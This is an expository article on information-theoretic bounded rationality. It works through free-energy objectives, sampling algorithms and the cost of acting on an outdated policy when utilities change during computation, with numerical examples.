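# Bounded rationality when the environment changes during the computation

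## Bounded rationality as a trade-off between utility and computation

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents, such as people, animals, robots or programs, choose when they have limited time, memory and computing power. One branch takes its mathematics from information theory and statistical physics. It describes a decision as a change from an old way of behaving to a better one, and penalizes larger changes more. It assumes that the utility of each action stays constant until the agent has acted. Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, stated this assumption explicitly and measured what an agent loses when the assumption doesn't hold.

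### From perfect to bounded rationality

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility (utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is), and finding that action takes it no computational effort. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) write the search as a program of a few lines that evaluates every option in turn, keeps the best so far, and returns it at the end. A real agent can do this for ten options, but it can't get through a very large set.

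Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioural Model of Rational Choice*, objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest on them. Simon argued that real people lack both the information and the computing ability to do this. They "satisfice" instead, which Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains as doing as well as they think is possible. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would most probably be eaten by a predator if it compared every possible path before choosing which way to flee.

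Ortega and colleagues list several ways later researchers made the idea precise. Epsilon-optimality requires only that a policy come close enough to the best one. Metalevel rationality weighs the utility of an answer against the resources used to compute it. Bounded optimality means finding the best program within given limits on computational complexity. Procedural accounts model the limits of the decision procedure explicitly, and the heuristics school replaces general optimality principles with collections of simple rules. Information-theoretic bounded rationality, the approach followed here, represents all the agent's limits as a single penalty on information.

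This differs from metalevel rationality, though the two sound much alike. An agent that sets out to maximise utility minus computing cost faces a second optimisation problem, typically harder than the first. Solving that problem also takes computation, which calls for a third optimisation, and so on. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by denying that the agent ever fully knows its own computing costs. The agent pursues utility alone, runs out of resources at a moment it did not foresee, and acts on what it has computed so far. The result looks like a deliberate balance of utility against cost only to an outside observer.

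### The objective and its solution

A *policy* is a probability distribution over the available actions, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $x$. Before computing anything, the agent has a *prior policy* $p_0$. The utility of each action $x$ then changes by $\Delta U(x)$, and the agent uses computation to move from $p_0$ to a policy that suits the new utilities.

The charge for moving is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence:

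$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl[\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)\bigr]$$

It is zero when $p$ equals $p_0$, and it grows as $p$ puts more weight on actions that were unlikely under $p_0$. If $p_0$ is split evenly between two actions and $p$ puts all its weight on one of them, it equals $\log 2$, which is one bit, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The *precision* $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. One unit of relative entropy costs $1/\beta$ units of utility, so computation gets cheaper as $\beta$ rises. The agent's objective is then

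$$\Delta F[p] = \sum_x p(x)\,\Delta U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is $E_p[\Delta U]$, the expected utility gain under $p$; the second is the cost of computation. For positive $\beta$ a single policy makes this as large as possible:

$$p_1(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x)}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x)}$$

In words: take the prior probability of each action, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's utility change, and divide by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This $p_1$ is the *equilibrium policy*. Putting it back into the objective gives the highest value an agent of that precision can reach, the *free energy difference*:

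$$\Delta F = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$$

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint (here, that probabilities sum to one). There is also a route without calculus. Rearranging the formula for $p_1$, as Grau-Moya and Braun do, gives $\Delta U(x) = \Delta F + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$. Substitute this into the objective, and the terms in $p_0$ cancel:

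$$\Delta F[p] = \Delta F - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_1)$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So every policy other than $p_1$ falls short of $\Delta F$ by its relative entropy from $p_1$, converted into utility.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the penalty on computation grows without bound, so the agent keeps $p_0$ and $\Delta F$ drops to the average utility change under the prior. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the agent is perfectly rational. It takes the best action with certainty, and $\Delta F$ equals that action's utility change. $\beta$ can also be negative, which Grau-Moya and Braun interpret as an adversarial environment. At every finite $\beta$, the solution only multiplies prior probabilities, so an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however good it has become.

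### An example with two actions

Grau-Moya and Braun run their simulations with two actions, $a$ and $b$, whose utilities change by −2 and 5. The prior policy gives each a probability of 0.5. At $\beta = 1$,

$$Z = 0.5\,e^{-2} + 0.5\,e^{5} \approx 74.27, \qquad \Delta F = \log 74.27 \approx 4.31$$

The equilibrium policy picks $b$ about 99.9% of the time. Its expected utility gain is 4.99 and the computation costs 0.69, close to one full bit at a price of one unit of utility per unit of relative entropy. The same sums for other precisions:

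| $\beta$ | Probability of $b$ | Expected utility gain | Cost of computation | $\Delta F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 2.68 | 0.58 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.971 | 4.79 | 1.12 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 4.99 | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 5.00 | 0.14 | 4.86 |
| → ∞ | 1.000 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

As precision increases, the penalty for computation rises and then falls. An agent with very low precision hardly moves from its prior, so its penalty is small. An agent with high precision moves all the way to $b$, but the penalty per unit of computation is low. Choosing $b$ with certainty can be worse than not computing at all. At $\beta = 0.1$, an agent that always chose $b$ would gain 5 and incur a penalty of 6.93, for a net result of −1.93, whereas an agent that did not compute would get 1.50.

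### Precision as search effort

Ortega and colleagues connect $\beta$ to a procedure an agent could follow. The agent draws an action at random from $p_0$ and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(\Delta U(x) - \Delta U_{\max})}$, where $\Delta U_{\max}$ is the utility change of the best action. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted actions follow $p_1$ exactly.

An agent with a low $\beta$ accepts bad options more often and needs fewer draws. In the example above, an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ accepts the bad action $a$ about half the time it comes up, and needs 1.34 draws on average. At $\beta = 1$, it accepts $a$ less than once in a thousand times and needs two draws on average. Ortega and colleagues also simulated the procedure with a million options. The number of draws grew roughly in proportion to $\beta$, while the utility of the accepted option rose by less and less.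 For a given $\beta$, the average number of draws depends on how utility is distributed under the prior, not on the number of options.

Relative entropy captures only part of the search effort, even in the model that motivates it. In this model, the computational penalty for a decision is the logarithm of the expected number of draws, divided by $\beta$. That logarithm is the relative entropy between $p_1$ and $p_0$, plus $\beta$ times the gap between the best action's utility and the expected utility. At $\beta = 0.1$ the two terms are 0.06 and 0.23, so most of the logarithm comes from the second term.

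In Ortega and Braun's second version, which is closer to Simon's, someone draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and remembers the highest number so far. More draws raise the expected maximum, with diminishing returns. For balls numbered one to ten and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, they calculate that it is best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that the distribution of the maximum approaches the form of $p_1$ as draws accumulate, with the number of draws in the role of $\beta$.

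### The words from physics

The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the usable part of a system's energy. It equals total energy minus temperature times entropy, a measure of disorder. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains this with the example of a gas in a closed box. If all the molecules flew to the left, they could drive a turbine. If they move randomly with the same total energy, only part of that energy is usable, because nobody knows the position and speed of each molecule.

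The agent's objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with negative utility replacing energy and $1/\beta$ replacing temperature. Utility enters with a negative sign because physical systems settle at low free energy, while the agent seeks high utility. The sign reversal applies to the whole expression, so Grau-Moya and Braun's $\Delta F$ is the negative of the one used in physics.

*Equilibrium* is the state a system settles into when its surroundings stay the same. The agent's equilibrium is $p_1$. *Work* is the energy that someone puts into the system by changing its conditions, for instance by pushing a piston into the box. An infinitely slow push requires work exactly equal to the free energy difference. A faster push requires more on average, and the excess escapes as heat while the gas settles. This loss is called *dissipation*. The corresponding quantity for the agent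 is *dissipated utility*, the free energy difference minus the net utility the agent obtained.

How literally to take the analogy with thermodynamics is partly a matter of taste. Ortega and Braun take it fairly literally. They argue that every agent is a physical thing, and that changing its information state means changing its physical state. Their model is a box with one molecule in it. Confining the molecule to half the volume fixes one bit and takes a definite amount of work. A coin, a door or a train that can face north or south also stores a bit, and setting it takes work in proportion to the information, with a different conversion factor for each. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) is more guarded and borrows only the mathematical form, with no literal temperature. The equations above need only this weaker reading. Economists who study rational inattention, in which attention is the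 scarce resource, use the same correspondence. In *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), the "temperature" is a conversion factor between utility and bits.

### Does relative entropy measure the cost of computing?

Ortega and Braun derive relative entropy from three requirements on the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost must depend only on the probability of the narrower set given the wider one, it must be higher when that probability is lower, and its total must be the same whether the narrowing happens at once or in two stages. Only a logarithm, $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$, satisfies all three, and relative entropy follows from it.

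The main doubt is whether this cost has much to do with real computing. Gottwald and Braun point out that any cost of this kind depends only on the first and last policies and ignores the process between them, so a fast program and a wasteful one that both turn $p_0$ into $p_1$ have the same cost. They accept the cost as a stand-in when only one resource varies, such as processing time. When time, memory and power consumption all vary, one number cannot settle how to weigh them. The proponents have long known about this gap. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) left the relation to time and space requirements for future work, Ortega and Braun did so again a year later, and Ortega and colleagues still wrote in 2015 that the exact relationship "is not known".

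*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) considers the same kind of trade-off with other divergences in place of relative entropy. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) notes that relative entropy is infinite in some cases, such as when a policy uses an action that the prior excluded, and proposes a different distance between policies.

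The modest part of the defence comes from *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), which argues that any resource must grow with the amount of information processed, so relative entropy can serve as a proxy for all of them. This argument doesn't establish how fast each resource grows. The more ambitious part rests on additivity: if a decision must require the same resources whether the agent makes it in one step or several, relative entropy is the only candidate left. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) tentatively suggests that relative entropy might describe the minimum resources that processing requires, which no smarter strategy can reduce. Gottwald and Braun claim less, treating the trade-off as an "as if" description and a baseline for comparison, much as coding theory gives limits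 on compression without supplying a code that reaches them.

This last position seems the safest. Additivity is a reasonable requirement for a cost, but the running time of an actual planner may not add up that way. The gap also matters most for time, since neither the objective nor its solution contains a duration. The closest link is a result that Ortega and Braun report for a standard model of choice between two options, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In that model, $\beta$ is proportional to the time the decision takes, but the options keep their values while the evidence comes in. In the antelope example, the theory represents the antelope's slowness as a penalty on information and assumes that the predator stays still until the antelope has chosen.

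## Why the environment must stay fixed during the computation

Grau-Moya and Braun write that once the agent has observed the utility change $\Delta U(x)$ and begun to compute, $\Delta U(x)$ must stay the same until the agent has drawn an action from the finished policy. This is the *fixed-environment assumption*: the utility of each action does not change while the agent computes and chooses. They had in mind both machines and people, particularly people whose surroundings change about as fast as they can react.

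The earlier accounts of the theory don't state the assumption that the environment stays fixed, though their examples depend on it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* describes an investor who reads up on several options and asks at the bank, and who loses out if the search goes on forever. The model treats this loss as a cost of searching, and the options don't change in value during the search. In Ortega and Braun's urn example, each ball goes back into the urn with its number unchanged, so the highest number seen so far remains valid.

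Two years after the assumption appeared in print, Ortega and colleagues built up the theory from single decisions to decision trees without mentioning it. They came close to mentioning it when they described an interrupted computation. The agent produces a series of provisional policies, which solve the problems $U - C_1$, $U - C_2$ and so on, where each $C$ is a different penalty. Nature secretly chooses which penalty ends the series. $U$ is the same in every problem, and only the penalty changes.

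The theory probably doesn't address changes during the computation because it compares two equilibrium policies, an old one and a new one. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017) point out in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* that such a comparison neglects both the time the change takes and the process of adapting. Because the theory doesn't represent time, it can't describe a change partway through the computation.

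### One objective, one utility function

The objective $\Delta F[p]$ contains a single function $\Delta U$, and the equilibrium policy $p_1$ is the best policy only for that function. If the utility changes become $\Delta U'$ before the agent acts, its policy should instead be proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U'(x)}$. Suppose the values in the two-action example, −2 and 5, swap during the computation. An agent with a precision of 1 still picks $b$ 99.9% of the time, even though $b$ is now worth −2.

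The assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because the policy depends only on the differences in utility between actions, so only those differences need to stay fixed. Adding the same amount $c$ to the utility of every action multiplies both the numerator of $p_1$ and $Z$ by $e^{\beta c}$, which cancels. For example, rain that makes every route home ten minutes slower gives nobody a reason to change route.

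### Finding an action takes time

The assumption would hold in any environment if the agent computed instantly, but real computation takes time. Computing $p_1$ in full is slow because $Z$ is a sum over every possible action. The agent can avoid this sum because it needs only one action drawn from $p_1$. Grau-Moya and colleagues give two algorithms for drawing it.

The random search described earlier, in which the agent draws actions from its prior until it accepts one, is called *rejection sampling*. In its general form, the agent accepts a draw $x$ with probability $e^{\beta(\Delta U(x) - T)}$, where $T$ is its aspiration level. $T$ must be at least as high as the best action's utility change. The search is fastest when the two are equal, and setting $T$ one unit higher multiplies the expected number of draws by $e^\beta$.

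The chance that any one draw ends the search is the acceptance probability averaged over the prior:

$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta(\Delta U(x)-T)} = \frac{Z}{e^{\beta T}}$$

Each draw is independent of the others, so the expected number of draws is one divided by this chance:

$$\bar n = \frac{e^{\beta T}}{Z}$$

Suppose 1,000 actions are equally likely under the prior, with one worth 5 and the rest worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, $Z = (e^5 + 999)/1000 \approx 1.147$, and the average number of draws is $\bar n = 148.4/1.147 \approx 129$. At $\beta = 2$, $Z \approx 23.03$ and $\bar n \approx 957$. The average is a poor guide to how long the environment must stay fixed, because some searches run far longer. Ortega and colleagues give the number of draws needed for the chance that none has been accepted to be at most a small $\delta$, which is $\log\delta / \log(1 - 1/\bar n)$, rounded up. The fourth column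 below uses $\delta = 0.01$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of taking the best action | Average draws | Draws for a 99% chance of finishing | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 12 | 54 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 129 | 594 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 64.4% | 644 | 2,964 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 95.7% | 957 | 4,404 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 1,000 | 4,602 | 6.90 |

So a more precise agent needs the utilities to stay fixed for longer. If they changed after 500 draws, an agent with $\beta = 1$ would already have chosen in about 98% of cases, and one with $\beta = 2$ in about 41%. The average number of draws levels off at 1,000, because a perfectly rational agent accepts only the best action, which it draws once in a thousand tries on average.

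Relative entropy captures only part of the search effort, and the last column shows that this part can be small. The expected number of draws, $\bar n$, is never below $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, but at $\beta = 1$ this lower bound is 1.7 draws, while the agent needs 129 on average. Most of those draws are worthless actions that the agent rejects, and it usually ends up accepting another worthless one, so its policy hardly moves from the prior. How long the environment must stay fixed depends on $\bar n$.

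The time a computation takes also depends on more than the number of draws. Ortega and colleagues note that rejection sampling can run in parallel, with the agent drawing many actions at once and returning any that it accepts. With a thousand processors, the agent with $\beta = 2$ would need about one and a half rounds on average. At least with this algorithm, extra hardware can make up for having little time before the environment changes.

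*Metropolis-Hastings sampling* needs no aspiration level. The agent keeps one current action and compares it with challengers:

1. Draw a first action $x$ from $p_0$.
2. Draw a challenger $x'$ from $p_0$.
3. If $x'$ is at least as good as $x$, switch to it. If it is worse, switch with probability $e^{\beta(\Delta U(x') - \Delta U(x))}$.
4. Go back to step 2 until the policy has settled, then take the current action.

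Occasional switches to a worse action let the process choose each action with its probability under $p_1$. Suppose the current action already follows $p_1$. The probability of being at $x$ and moving to $x'$ is then proportional to $p_0(x)\,p_0(x')$ times the smaller of $e^{\beta\Delta U(x)}$ and $e^{\beta\Delta U(x')}$. This expression is the same with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, so moves between any two actions are equally likely in either direction. Physicists call this property *detailed balance*, and it keeps the distribution at $p_1$.

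Rejection sampling delivers an exact draw from $p_1$ after a finite but unpredictable number of tries. Metropolis-Hastings is in general exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and the formula for $\bar n$ does not apply to it. In the example with 1,000 actions, however, the two methods run at the same pace. The gap between the agent's policy and $p_1$ shrinks by 1/129 of its current size per step at $\beta = 1$, and by 1/957 at $\beta = 2$. Closing 99% of the gap takes 594 steps at $\beta = 1$ and 4,404 at $\beta = 2$.

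The algorithms differ in how they cope with a change partway through the computation. In the theory, the agent observes $\Delta U$ once and then computes, so it misses any later change. But a rejection sampler could look up the current utility at each draw. Its past rejections don't affect later draws, so an action it accepts after the change follows the new equilibrium policy exactly, provided that $T$ is still high enough. If some action's utility has risen above $T$, the agent always accepts that action when it is drawn but still picks it too rarely overall. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler carries its current action over from the old environment and needs more steps before that action stops influencing the result. The assumption of a fixed environment is therefore stricter than rejection sampling requires if the agent keeps checking the utility, although the draws it made before the change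 are wasted.

### A sudden jump or a slow drift

An environment can change abruptly and still meet the condition if it then stays fixed long enough for the agent to finish computing. The size of the change doesn't matter. For the agent with $\beta = 2$ in the example, a fixed period of about 4,400 draws is enough in 99 cases out of 100. Chess fits this pattern because the opponent's move can transform the position, which then stays fixed while the player thinks.

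An environment that changes slowly but continuously always violates the assumption, but the harm is small if the utilities move little during one computation. If no action's utility moves by more than $\varepsilon$ in that time, then no action's equilibrium probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$, because the numerator and $Z$ each change by at most a factor of $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 1.22 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 10$. A more precise agent, with a higher $\beta$, can therefore have a policy that is more sensitive to the same drift. It also generally has to search for longer, so the utilities drift further.

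Grau-Moya and Braun compare a utility change that arrives all at once with the same total change spread over many small steps. They show that the loss from acting on an outdated policy vanishes as the change becomes infinitely slow. Whether a change counts as slow depends on the agent. Grau-Moya and colleagues state this requirement more loosely, describing the environment as roughly constant over the short time scale of *deliberation*, the computation an agent does after a change in utility and before it acts.

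### Within a time step

The assumption as first stated covers one decision. In their 2017 extension, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the utility change many times, but only between time steps $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_N$. Utility is constant within each step, so the agent faces a series of decision problems and chooses one action in each. The agent's actions can't influence the changes, and it doesn't know them in advance, so the best it can do is optimise for the current utility.

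The extension therefore keeps the original assumption, but applies it within each step. It can be used to study what happens when a step is too short for the computation and the agent has to act on an unfinished policy, but even then the utility doesn't change until the agent has acted. Grau-Moya and colleagues also keep the precision $\beta$ constant over the whole series and start the agent in equilibrium, and they acknowledge that these two conditions may limit how general their results are.

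### Over a whole plan

Some agents choose a whole sequence of actions at once, such as a route through a maze or the pushes that swing a pendulum upright. Grau-Moya and colleagues treat the sequence as a single large action with its own utility, which must not change while the agent generates the sequence. Rewards may still differ from one step of the plan to the next, as long as the schedule of rewards stays the same.

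The decision trees of Ortega and colleagues make clear why a plan is more exposed than a single choice. Every branch of the tree carries a reward, and the agent works out the value of each branching point backwards from the ends. With the same precision everywhere, the value of a point $s$ is

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_x p_0(x\,|\,s)\,e^{\beta[R(x|s) + F(sx)]}$$

where $R(x\,|\,s)$ is the reward for taking action $x$ at $s$, and $F(sx)$ is the value of the point that $x$ leads to. If a reward at the far end changes after the agent has done this calculation, every value on the way back to the root is out of date, including those that decide the first move.

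In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) consider plans with no final step. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and a reward for each move. In their version, the probabilities and rewards don't change over time, though they don't list this as an assumption. The planner starts with an arbitrary guess at the value of every state and repeatedly revises all the guesses. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the guesses converge to a single set of values.

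The further ahead the planner looks, the longer the rules have to hold. Each round of revision multiplies the influence of the starting guess by the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it takes 44 rounds to bring this influence below 1% of its original size, and with 0.99 it takes 459.

The same planner can distrust its model of the world and prepare for worse outcomes than it expects. This protects it against mistaken beliefs about the probabilities, but the probabilities themselves are fixed. With unlimited data, the planner's beliefs would settle on the true probabilities, which they could not do if those probabilities kept changing.

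### Across many decisions

So far the prior policy has been a given. An agent that faces many different environments could ask which prior would serve it best on average, and Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, work this out. Environment $y$ turns up with probability $p(y)$, and action $x$ is worth $U(x,y)$ in it. The agent wants the prior $p(x)$ and the policies $p(x\,|\,y)$ that maximise the usual objective, averaged over the environments:

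$$\sum_y p(y)\,\Delta F_y[p]$$

In environment $y$, $\Delta F_y[p]$ is expected utility minus a penalty for computation. The utility of action $x$ is $U(x,y)$, the policy is $p(x\,|\,y)$, and the prior is $p(x)$.

The solution has two parts:

$$p(x\,|\,y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\,p(x)\,e^{\beta U(x,y)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x\,|\,y)$$

The equation on the left gives the familiar equilibrium policy for each environment. The equation on the right sets the best prior to the average of these policies, because the average is the distribution from which the policies have the smallest overall relative entropy.

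Each equation depends on the other's solution, so the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which comes from the theory of data compression, alternates between them. It starts with any prior that gives every action some probability. Each round computes the policy for each environment, then averages the policies with the weights $p(y)$ to get the new prior. The rounds repeat until the prior stops changing. Because every round uses the weights $p(y)$, the result is the best prior only for that mix of environments.

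The two actions $a$ and $b$ illustrate how much depends on the mix of environments. In environment A, $a$ is worth 5 and $b$ is worth −2. In environment B, the values are swapped. A occurs 90% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best prior gives $a$ a probability of 0.90. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives $a$ a probability of 1, because an agent that can compute so little does best to ignore environment B.

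If A and B swap frequencies, the agent with $\beta = 0.1$ keeps choosing $a$, and its average utility drops from 4.3 to −1.3. Since $b$ has a prior probability of zero, no amount of computation would make the agent choose it. The agent with $\beta = 1$ still chooses correctly about 99% of the time in environment B, but the computation for a typical decision now subtracts 2.24 units of utility, up from 0.10.

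Blahut-Arimoto requires the agent to know $p(y)$ and to calculate each $Z(y)$. Grau-Moya and Braun also propose a way to learn the prior from experience. The agent encounters a random environment, finds an action by rejection sampling, and then adjusts its prior slightly to make that action more likely. They tested the method in simulations with ten actions, five environments and random utilities between 0 and 1. The learned prior converged to the Blahut-Arimoto solution, more slowly for agents with higher precision, and the number of draws per decision fell as the prior improved.

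If the prior in the example with 1,000 actions gave the best action a probability of 10%, the average search would take about 9 draws at $\beta = 1$ and 10 at $\beta = 2$, down from 129 and 957. An agent with a good prior can therefore tolerate an environment that changes much more often. But it can learn this prior only if the mix of environments stays the same for long enough, and learning is slower than searching. Convergence in the simulations relied on every environment coming from the same $p(y)$.

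Similarity between successive decisions can also make learning worthwhile. Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss agents that have to act before they can adapt, so adapting helps them only in later decisions. They point out that adapting brings no benefit if the utilities can change arbitrarily, and that their own examples tacitly assumed small changes that add up.

### Fixed and stationary

Statisticians call a random process *stationary* when the probabilities that govern it stay the same over time, even if its value changes constantly. For example, a coin tossed every millisecond is a stationary process. If each toss determines which of two actions has the higher utility, the utilities will change hundreds of times while an agent spends a second choosing. A utility function that changes once a day, with no fixed probabilities governing the changes, is not stationary, but it stays the same during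 nearly every one-second decision.

Only the condition across decisions resembles stationarity, since it allows the environment to differ at each decision as long as $p(y)$ stays the same. The other forms require a particular utility function to stay fixed for some period. Grau-Moya and colleagues make the same distinction. They fix their sequence of utility functions in advance, with no probability distribution over it, and contrast this with an analysis in which a random signal from a stationary distribution drives the system. Without a distribution, one cannot calculate how much information the agent's state carries about the signal. They add that allowing random utility changes in their framework would be straightforward.

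## An agent whose policy is one step out of date

A driver who comes upon an obstacle keeps steering as before for a moment, because noticing it takes time. Grau Moya (2016), in *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, uses this example to introduce a simple model of *lag*, the delay between a change in the environment and the moment the agent's policy reflects it. The model goes back to Grau-Moya and Braun, and its order of events is:

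1. The utilities change.
2. The agent acts on its old policy.
3. The agent notices the change and computes the new equilibrium policy, completely and at once.

In this model, the agent computes instantly and without error, but its policy is one step out of date, so any loss comes from the lag alone.

### A single sudden change

The agent starts with the policy $p_0$, which is the best it can do under the old utilities at its precision $\beta$. The utility of each action then changes by $\Delta U(x)$, and the agent draws its action from $p_0$. On average it gains

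$$\overline{U}_{\text{net}} = E_{p_0}[\Delta U] = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\Delta U(x)$$

An agent of the same precision that adapted in time would have reached the free energy difference $\Delta F$. The dissipated utility is the gap between the two:

$$\begin{aligned}
\overline{U}_{\text{diss}} &= \Delta F - E_{p_0}[\Delta U] \\
&= \Delta F - E_{p_0}\Bigl[\Delta F + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\log p_1 - \log p_0\bigr)\Bigr] \\
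&= \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,E_{p_0}\bigl[\log p_0 - \log p_1\bigr] \\
&= \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $\Delta U$ with the rearranged formula for the equilibrium policy $p_1$. In the third line, $\Delta F$ cancels because the average of a constant is the constant, and the minus sign swaps the two logarithms. This leaves the relative entropy. The result is also a special case of the earlier formula $\Delta F[p] = \Delta F - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_1)$, with $p = p_0$. An agent that stays at $p_0$ has no cost of computation, so all of its shortfall is dissipation.

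In the example with two equally likely actions, whose utilities change by −2 and 5, the old policy gains 1.5 on average. At $\beta = 1$ the free energy difference is 4.31, so the agent wastes about 2.81, nearly two thirds of what it could have had. The relative entropy gives the same number. The equilibrium policy picks $a$ with probability 0.00091, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.00091} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99909} \approx 3.15 - 0.35 \approx 2.81$$

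The order of the two policies in the relative entropy matters. The penalty for computation is the relative entropy of the new policy from the old one, $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$, which is only 0.69 here. Dissipation is the relative entropy in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$, which is large when the old policy still gives weight to actions that have almost none under the new one. An agent that adapted in time would gain 4.99 and incur the penalty of 0.69. The agent with the old policy gains 1.50 and incurs no penalty before it acts. It therefore gains 3.49 less but avoids the 0.69, which leaves the loss of 2.81 (up to rounding).

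### The same change in several steps

Now let the same total change arrive in $N$ equal steps of $\Delta U(x)/N$. In each step the agent acts on the policy it has and then adapts fully:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p_{t-1}(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x)/N}}{\sum_{x'} p_{t-1}(x')\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x')/N}}$$

The argument for the single change applies to every step, with $p_{t-1}$ as the old policy and $p_t$ as the new one. The total is

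$$\mathcal{U}^N_{\text{diss}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_{t-1}\,\|\,p_t)$$

After $N$ updates the exponential factors multiply to $e^{\beta\Delta U(x)}$, so the agent ends with the same policy it would have reached in one jump. The sums in the denominators also multiply to the original $Z$, so the free energy differences of the steps add up to the original $\Delta F$. Dividing the change into steps affects only the net utility.

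With four steps, the utilities of $a$ and $b$ change by −0.5 and 1.25 each time. At $\beta = 1$ the calculation runs as follows, with totals taken before rounding:

| Step | Probability of $b$ when the agent acts | Net utility | Free energy difference | Dissipated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.717 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.991 | 1.120 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 1.199 | 1.225 | 0.027 |
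| 4 | 0.995 | 1.241 | 1.246 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 3.805 | 4.308 | 0.502 |

So the agent wastes about 0.50, down from 2.81. It learns from the first step which action is improving, and it has mostly switched to $b$ by the time the later increments arrive.

### What the sum counts

The totals above are easy to misread as payoff collected over time. Grau-Moya and colleagues define the total utility gain as

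$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[U(x_{n-1},t_n) - U(x_{n-1},t_{n-1})\bigr]$$

Each term measures how much the value of the agent's current action rises or falls when the world changes. The sum leaves out the utility the agent gains when it later switches to a better action. Physicists make the same distinction between work, which they count while the molecules stay where they are, and heat, which comes from the molecules rearranging afterwards.

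The choice of measure affects which kind of change is better for the agent. Suppose the agent with $\beta = 1$ instead collected the full value of its action, relative to the starting level, at each of four time points. If the whole change came at the first point, it would collect 1.5 and then 4.99 three times, or about 16.5. If the change came in four steps, it would collect only about 10.9, because $b$ reaches its full value only at the end. The agent accumulates much more payoff under the sudden change, although it wastes over five times as much utility by the measure of Grau-Moya and Braun.

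The measure also explains why an agent that adapts after acting has a net utility of 4.31, not 4.99, in the slow limit of infinitely many steps, even though this sum subtracts nothing for its computation. The agent loses the other 0.69 at the start of the process, when it still divides its choices between $a$ and $b$ and so captures only part of each increment in $b$.

### How the loss depends on precision and speed

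Grau-Moya and Braun simulated the four-step version of the example over a range of precisions. In the first step the net utility is the same for every $\beta$, since $p_0$ doesn't depend on it. But a more precise agent could have gained more from adapting in time, so its dissipated utility in that step is higher. In the later steps the precise agent does better because it has already moved to $b$. The figures for the example are:

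| $\beta$ | Dissipated, sudden change | Dissipated, four steps | Share of the four-step loss in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.44 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.81 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 5 | 3.36 | 0.74 | over 99.9% |
| → ∞ | 3.50 | 0.875 | 100% |

At $\beta = 5$ the agent wastes about 0.74 in utility over the four steps, nearly all of it before it can react. Grau-Moya and Braun call this first loss unavoidable, and they warn that in other environments an agent could waste a lot of utility despite a high precision. The waste stops quickly in their simulation because the utilities move in a straight line, which keeps the best action the same after the first step.

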